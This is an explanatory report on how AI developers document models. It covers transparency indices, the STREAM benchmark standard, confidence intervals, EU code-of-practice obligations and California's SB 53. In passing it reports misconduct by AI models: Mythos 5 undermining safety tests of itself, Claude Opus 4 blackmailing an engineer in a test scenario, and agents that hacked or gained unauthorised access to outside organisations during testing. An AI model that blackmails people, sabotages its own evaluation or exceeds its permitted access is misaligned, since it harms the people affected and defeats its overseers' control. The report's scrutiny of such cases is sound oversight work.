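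The other study in the *Atlas* covered 50 models. A program searched the web for documentation on each one, and three language models voted on whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent. This process cost less than $3. Safety evaluations and critical risks accounted for 45 of the 100 possible points. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60. Together, the models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116).

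The ranking partly reflects the weights that the researchers chose. Each of those three topics is worth four points per model, so the 50 models could lose up to 200 points on each. They lost 74 percent of the available points on deception. Red-teaming results are worth only one point per model, so they could not have topped the list however badly developers reported them.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that prompting a model to produce child sexual abuse imagery is illegal in the United States, so developers test substitutes or avoid such tests.

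The researchers do not report checking the language models' votes against human judgement. They also say their scorecard has 23 subsections, but their table lists 36. xAI's high score is also a reason for caution. Another study from December 2025 gave xAI only 14 points out of 100, and *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6, a model from 2026, as the first Grok with extensive documentation.

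### What companies disclose

That study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was the latest edition of an index that scores companies rather than cards. It used 100 indicators, each a piece of information, such as the amount of training data, that a company either discloses adequately or does not. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time.

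| Edition | Companies or developers | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Developers submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

The fall from 58 to 41 may overstate any loss of openness, because the test also became harder. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Previously, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time.

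Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The breakdown by subject is more useful than the average:

| Subject | Points available | Average earned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
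| Use and effects after release | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs. Most companies published test results for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make scores unreliable.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into taking part. Wan and colleagues sent each company a draft, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average after the companies responded. IBM's record score of 95 therefore reflects its overall disclosure, including what it submitted to the index, not just its model card.

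Finding the information is difficult even for experts. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the researchers searched by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found more than the researchers had on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to remove. An automated study without such a check, like the one in the *Atlas*, could therefore both miss information and count irrelevant material.

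Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. All five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, the disclosure norm sets a minimum, and criticism alone may not push these companies much above it.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

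A low checklist score shows that information is missing, but only a close reading of a card shows how the gaps affect particular claims. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research organisation Simula, provides such a reading of the June 2026 card and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

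Simula's researchers concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods. Others required very large computing budgets, or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. According to Simula, nobody outside Anthropic could use the models when it published the analysis, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export control order.

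The researchers also found that the card's presentation was more reassuring than its contents. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at blocking prompt injections, which are malicious inputs that change a model's instructions. Anthropic reported all of this, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", in the words of Simula's announcement.

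This is good evidence of selective emphasis, but not of concealment, since the researchers found the regressions in Anthropic's own card. Simula's announcement does not give the original rate, so it is unclear how serious the sevenfold increase is. It could be a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, for example, or from 10 to 70 percent.

Simula found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about test questions in its training data and about how its models compared with others. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about those test questions, and had added a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

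### The STREAM standard and one virology test

Researchers have also tried to specify what a developer should report about a dangerous-capability test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

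- **Threat relevance:** what the test measures, which danger it relates to and what a typical question looks like
- **Test construction and grading:** the number and format of the questions, and who or what graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance
- **Model performance:** the scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions
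- **Baseline:** how human experts or another suitable comparison performed
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded and what evidence would have changed its mind

A card earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The information has to be in the card itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Because STREAM covers only reporting, a developer can meet the standard by clearly describing a bad test.

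*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The table covers the criteria the paper discusses for this test in the April 2025 o3 card.

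| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI reported for o3 |
|---|---|
| An example question and answer | None |
| The answer format | Multiple choice with one correct answer |
| Any departure from the designers' recommended method | None noted, but the designers published their recommendation later |
| A full account of elicitation | Not enough detail |
| A representative score | 59%, the same as the earlier model o1 |
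| A measure of uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval |
| Human performance | Included |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Not stated concretely |

The answer format made a large difference. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. In SecureBio's own tests on that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI's card showed no progress on this test, probably because the easier version could no longer separate the two models. SecureBio made its recommendation after the card was published, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

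Google's card had the opposite strengths, with labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores. Its chart of six chemical and biological tests compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made the new model look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

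A version of the virology test also appears in the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under STREAM, developers should state who created a test, but Anthropic did not add a note on the contribution of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) until two days after publishing the card.

Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one developer across the three 2025 cards. No developer even partly met the other seven. For any single test, Google met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic met at most 11 of 23. All three cards would improve considerably if each company copied the others' best practices.

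All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were grading the cards against their own standard. It came out after the version of Google's card they used and after the other two cards. They showed their assessments to the companies and invited objections. They warn that three cards from one spring may not represent later practice, and they have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

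### What a percentage can hide

STREAM asks for the number of runs because the same percentage can be strong or weak evidence. Suppose a developer writes that a model completed a dangerous task "30 percent of the time". That could mean 3 successes in 10 runs or 30 in 100. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, shows the difference:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

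Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the calculation is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, which gives an interval of about 11 to 60 percent.

| Successes | Runs | Reported rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

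If the developer treats a 50 percent success rate as the point where a model becomes dangerous, 30 successes in 100 runs are good evidence that the model is below it, but 3 successes in 10 runs are not.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. If an earlier model succeeded once in 10 runs, its interval is about 2 to 40 percent. The developer could truthfully write that the success rate had tripled, although the two intervals overlap widely and the difference might be due to chance.

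Anthropic's Opus 4 card has the same problem. It gives its best-known number, an 84 percent blackmail rate, without the number of runs. The confidence interval would be about 65 to 94 percent with 25 runs, but about 82 to 86 percent with 1,000.

An average is also a poor measure of what a persistent user could achieve. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. McCaslin and colleagues therefore expect the average and the best score to usually be the most informative results.

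More runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. If the testers used poor prompts or left safeguards switched on, the model's real ability could be higher than the top of the interval. STREAM's criteria therefore also cover how the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

### Audit cards and evaluation cards

Two other proposals deal with information that STREAM mostly leaves out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that would state who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The auditors would also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. This information could go in a section of an existing system card.

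Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 on access and resources. The score for integrity, which includes how the auditors were chosen and paid, was 0.15, because only three of the 20 reports included even minimal information. The three-point scale is crude, and some reports came from developers testing their own models, who may have had no outside auditor to choose or pay. The low score for access and resources is harder to excuse, since internal testers also have limited time and computing power.

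METR's note on its work on Claude Opus 5.5 covers how much time METR had, the lack of payment and Anthropic's right to edit. It shows that an evaluator can provide such information briefly and without any obvious security risk.

Evaluation cards deal with individual test results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a system that collects published scores and automatically adds what is known about each benchmark and model. Developers do not have to fill in another form. The system traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" turns out to refer to its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. The system also warns readers about four things:

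1. whether settings needed to repeat the test are missing
2. how complete the documentation is
3. whether the developer or someone else reported the score
4. whether other reports of the same test used different settings or got different scores

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5 percent of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the test. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

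These figures are the broadest evidence for the complaint that outsiders can't check the results. But they probably overstate how much developers withhold, because the system draws on shared databases, and a setting may be missing only because nobody copied it from the developer's PDF.

The proposal is also meant to make long documents easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, and found that developers often ran different tests, or the same test under different conditions. A shared record of test settings would at least show which scores are comparable, while making each card longer would not solve the problem.

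### What a card cannot contain on release day

Even a card that met all these standards would not show how people use the model after release. A developer can run trials and estimate risks beforehand, but on the first day it cannot know how many people will misuse the model or which failures will be common. A card published on time, as critics demanded in 2025, necessarily lacks this information.

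Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* examines what the public learns after a model is released. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess 13 organisations on four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on societal effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.

The leading organisations had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. Partnership on AI concluded that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But the public does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report cases of child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse is unknown. Companies also pay more attention to feedback on security than on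 broader safety concerns.

Partnership on AI's ratings for the rest of the field are less clear. Progress on usage information is rated "Limited" in one summary table and "Moderate" in another, while progress on reporting incidents is rated "Limited" in both.

Companies that run models on their own servers can study usage without compromising privacy, according to the report, but reporting on the effects of open models is very difficult in practice. A developer that releases a model for download may not know what people do with it.

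Developers could add later findings to the card. Anthropic already updates its cards, but the June 11 changes to the Fable 5 card were mostly corrections to labels, descriptions and spelling. If developers added a section on incidents and misuse after six months, readers could see whether the tests had predicted the right problems.

### Why developers leave details out

OpenAI withheld technical details of GPT-4 because of competition and safety, and similar arguments apply to the details of safety tests. A realistic question about modifying a pathogen could help someone who wants to do it, and a precise account of how testers got around a safeguard could help attackers. Publishing a whole benchmark also lets its questions end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless.

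These are good reasons to withhold some material, and STREAM allows for them. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of an example, or show the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then publicly confirms that it has seen them. Publishing one example question would do little to contaminate a benchmark. Safety is a weak reason to omit the number of runs, the confidence interval or the human baseline, as it was for the numbers missing from the GPT-4 card.

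Partnership on AI warns, however, that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern information disclosed privately, which cannot give the public the same grounds for trust as published information.

Trade secrets may explain other omissions. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers keep their elicitation methods private partly because the methods could be commercially valuable, though this is a guess, not something the companies told them. Competition would also help explain why companies scored lowest on data and computing power in the transparency index. IBM nevertheless earned all 34 points for inputs, so a commercial developer can disclose them fully. But IBM's models do not compete with the most capable ones, and a frontier developer would probably lose more by disclosing as much.

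Companies gave Wan and colleagues several reasons for not taking part in the index. One said its team was too busy to prepare a report, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

Lack of time is a more serious problem. Developers often write cards under commercial deadlines, with material from many internal teams and outside testers. Running a test ten times as often, or recruiting experts for a human baseline, takes time and money they may not have before a release. But McCaslin and colleagues found that developers can meet many of their criteria with only a few sentences, and developers can take some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions, from the benchmark's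 original paper.

STREAM gives credit to developers who disclose that they did not do some of the more expensive work. For example, a developer that has not tested the model under alternative conditions can still get full credit on that criterion by saying so and explaining why.

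## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them in detail. Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers, whereas California requires public reports. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the Act. The code covers many facts that researchers had found missing from system cards, but companies have to disclose most of them only to a regulator.

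### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, which usually means the company that developed it. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits
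- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and Annex XII lists the minimum information that providers must give to companies that build on the model. The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models if their providers also publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and information on the model's architecture and use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

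*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale damage, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. A model has such capabilities if they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, which was also the test in the 2024 Seoul promises.

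Providers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattacks, and test them, including through adversarial testing, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Their technical documentation must also cover evaluation results and any red-teaming, according to the firm's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*.

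### How a voluntary code helps companies comply

Under both articles, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies and other interested groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

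A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must still obey the Act and use "alternative adequate means" to show the European Commission that it complies. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission said signatories would have more predictability because it would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the code. However, following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

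The table shows how the Act and the code divide the information.

| Audience | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Technical documentation on any general-purpose model | When it asks |
| AI Office | Safety and Security Model Report on a model with systemic risk | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| National authorities | A less precise version of the technical documentation | When the AI Office asks on their behalf |
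| Companies that build on the model | Facts about its uses, size, data and technical requirements | Without having to ask; answers to further questions normally within 14 days |
| The public | A summary of the training content and, for some models with systemic risk, summaries of safety documents | The code sets no deadline for the safety summaries |

### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form that collects the facts required of all providers. Using the form is optional, but signatories must have the information ready when they put a model on the market, keep it up to date, and retain old versions until ten years after the model's release.

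The *Model Documentation Form* marks each item with the audience it is meant for. This is a summary:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, release dates and any earlier model it was made from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| General type of architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices in the model and its training, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
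| Number of parameters (a measure of size) | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distribution and licence | Channels used in the EU, with a link to the licence | Same as the AI Office | Channels open to them and the type of licence |
| Extras on offer, such as training code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usage policy, intended or prohibited uses, and suitable or unsuitable kinds of product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
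| How to integrate the model, with the hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |
| Types of data, general sources and how the provider processed them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, and checked it for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days, and days of chip use | A range of months | No |
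| Computing operations used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training, and computation needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

The differences in precision limit what each audience can learn. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the AI Office would receive that figure and a national authority would receive only 10²⁵. The authority could not distinguish the model from one trained with three times as much computing power. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the number of parameters among the facts that must be given to companies that build on a model, but the form gives them only a range, the highest being "more than 1 trillion".

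Providers must give these companies their part of the form without being asked. The AI Office must request its part, stating the legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. It could therefore go years without seeing a completed form for a particular model. Whoever receives the information must keep it confidential.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset construction in 2023. A European regulator can now obtain all three for a new model, and business customers learn its approximate size. The code's Transparency chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this information.

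The form's recommended lengths for written answers add up to about 3,000 words, while some of Anthropic's 2026 system cards run to hundreds of pages. The form has no field for benchmark scores or safety test results, which make up most of a system card. Its only item on bias concerns the training data, so a provider can complete it without testing whether the model performs worse for some groups of people. Such testing, called disaggregated evaluation, was the main purpose of the 2019 model card.

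### The Safety and Security Model Report

Safety tests belong in a separate document for models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report before putting such a model on the market. Samwald and colleagues divide it into five parts:

1. **The model.** The company describes the model's architecture, capabilities, training and expected use. It also explains how it intends the model to behave and provides the system prompt.
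2. **Reasons for going ahead.** It justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, states which foreseeable changes would undermine the justification, and explains how it made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it.
3. **Risks and safeguards.** It estimates the risks with and without safeguards and gives all relevant test results. It also describes the limits of its safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.
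4. **Outside reports.** It includes available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. If no independent evaluator took part, it must explain why the code allowed this.
5. **Changes to the wider risks.** It tells the AI Office about developments that could affect how companies assess and reduce systemic risks under the code, such as a much more efficient way to train models.

The third part addresses several gaps that researchers found in published cards. Companies must explain how they ran and scored each test, how they tried to get the model's best performance, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human results. They must also describe the access and resources given to their own testers and to outside evaluators. The reports in the audit card study were weak on this point. Anka Reuel, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, co-wrote that study.

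Companies must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. By contrast, OpenAI cherry-picked the examples in the GPT-4 card. Five samples are too few to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but random selection makes it harder to leave out typical failures. For Anthropic's blackmail scenario, for instance, an official could read several complete runs and judge how strongly the setup pushed the model towards blackmail.

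A company must give the AI Office an unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market, except where national security law requires redactions. The AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith. Even then, the company must promptly send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risks. The maximum delay, about three weeks, is almost as long as the public waited for Google's first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a regulator would have the company's justification in the meantime.

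Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If they deliberately change a model, they must finish the update before releasing the new version. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe.

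The code also requires companies to report serious incidents after a model's release. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. These reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but not automatically to the public.

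### What Measure 10.2 leaves to the company

Measure 10.2, on public transparency, requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports and safety frameworks "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove material to keep the safeguards effective or "to protect sensitive commercial information".

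The word "necessary" can be read in very different ways. A company could argue that a public summary is not necessary to assess the risks because the AI Office already has the full report. Researchers could reply that outsiders often find mistakes that a company and a regulator miss, and need published results to do so. Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides, so in practice the company decides first and the AI Office may challenge its decision later.

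A company also doesn't have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the model must meet three conditions when compared with a model that already counts as safe:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
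- The company knows of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

This exemption is narrower than the one OpenAI claimed for GPT-4.1, because the new model is compared with a model that counts as safe, not with the most powerful model available. The company must also justify the comparison to the AI Office in its Model Report. But a model already on the market when the code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's risk assessment, if the company knows that model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

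### How much the code took from existing cards

Recital 89 of the Act encourages developers of free and open-source tools to use model cards and data sheets, which it describes as "widely adopted documentation practices". This does not apply to general-purpose models, for which the Act has its own lists of required information.

Those lists still resemble the 2019 model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed sections on model details, intended use and training data, and all three subjects appear in Annex XI and the form. The sections missing from the form, such as factors and quantitative analyses, are the ones that developers on Hugging Face mostly neglected.

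The safety chapter is closer to a system card. Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o on nearly the same four subjects in 2024. The overlap does not prove that the code's list came from OpenAI, since governments and researchers worried about the same dangers. The Act also required the code to take international approaches into account.

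The chapter's definitions give industry habits some legal weight. "Best practice" means whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to manage risk at a given time, so a testing method that all the large developers use could become part of the standard by which the AI Office judges them. The code often requires more, though, such as "state of the art" testing, which it defines as going beyond best practice.

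The drafting history gives little sign of a move towards publication. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already encouraged signatories to consider public disclosure, and the final chapter keeps the same wording. The change was in favour of business customers. The draft required companies to provide additional information "in a timely manner", while the final text requires it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

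### Who signed

The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on August 1, 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta had already declined to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, fewer than before, with no explanation for the drop. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among them, but Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not. The Commission lists xAI separately because the company signed only the safety chapter, so xAI must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

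OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to publish system cards, including those for GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. These cards describe risk assessments and safeguards in more detail than the high-level summary in Measure 10.2, so the measure probably requires little more of either company. Under the measure, however, a signatory that stopped publishing such results would have to explain to the AI Office why publication was no longer necessary.

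### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are both in this group.

The Commission can now request documents and run its own evaluations of a model. For violations such as inadequate safeguards, it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

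The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers and so was in a better position to know. Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

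- One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The second set shows that many companies had not met one of the Act's few duties to inform the public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients, so it is unclear how many of the 30 had signed the code.

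Lawyers describe the force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls requests for information legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only for giving a false or misleading answer. Its account is less clear about whether the same applies to model providers. Companies that signed the transparency chapter have in any case promised to supply requested documentation by the AI Office's deadline.

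In October it became public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The requests followed incidents during testing that summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Those disclosures may have been incident reports rather than system cards, so the AI Office was not necessarily judging the cards.

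Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Virkkunen maintains that its rules apply throughout a model's life, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. The safety chapter supports her view for signatories, who promised to assess risks during development and to report serious incidents at any stage. But they have to provide a Model Report only when they put a model on the market. If an unreleased model causes an incident, the AI Office may have to investigate without that report.

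Virkkunen also told reporters that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous. Her position is sensible, but it could make developers more careful about what they admit in a public card. Confidential reports reduce that problem, which is one of the better arguments for the EU's approach.

As of October 11, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The requests were not a finding that any company had broken the law, Arab48 notes. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. By December, the AI Office had opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

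## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to publish a report by the day they release a frontier model. The requirement is light. In the two months before the bill passed, lawmakers dropped several stronger requirements, including one to explain the release of any model that would pose a catastrophic risk.

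### What developers have to publish

The rule is in subdivision (c) of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report has seven basic items:

1. the address of the developer's website
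2. a way for people to contact the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages it supports
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer". It must also summarise:

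- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, which it carries out under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

Under the deemed-compliance clause, a developer complies if it publishes the information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". It could also put the information on a separate web page, so a card is optional.

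Under the law's next sentence, a developer "is encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. A company can therefore comply by publishing a much thinner report than its competitors do.

The seven basic items would fit in a paragraph. The four summaries could also be short, because the law sets no length or level of detail for them. In the third summary, a company might write that two outside organisations had tested the model for chemical and biological risks, without naming them or saying how much time they had.

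The basic items resemble the "model details" and "intended use" sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, while the summaries contain some of the same information as a system card. None of the eleven items concerns training data, benchmark scores or performance for different groups of people.

The summaries are also limited to catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the whole act in an archive of AI laws, gives the definition. The model must be at risk of materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so in one of three ways:

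- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Extortion is on the list, but blackmailing one engineer, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's test, falls far short of the threshold. A company could probably leave such a result out of its report, along with its findings on bias, child safety or model welfare.

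### How the 2025 disputes would look under the law

Some of the disputes over late and missing cards would go differently under SB 53. Google defended its delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. The law exempts access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google said it wanted feedback, but it also opened the model to all its free users, so it would have had trouble arguing that the release was mainly a test. If the model was above the law's computing threshold, Google would have had to publish the card at release instead of 22 days later.

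OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would also need to be based on the computing power used to train it. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, regardless of how it compares with the best model available.

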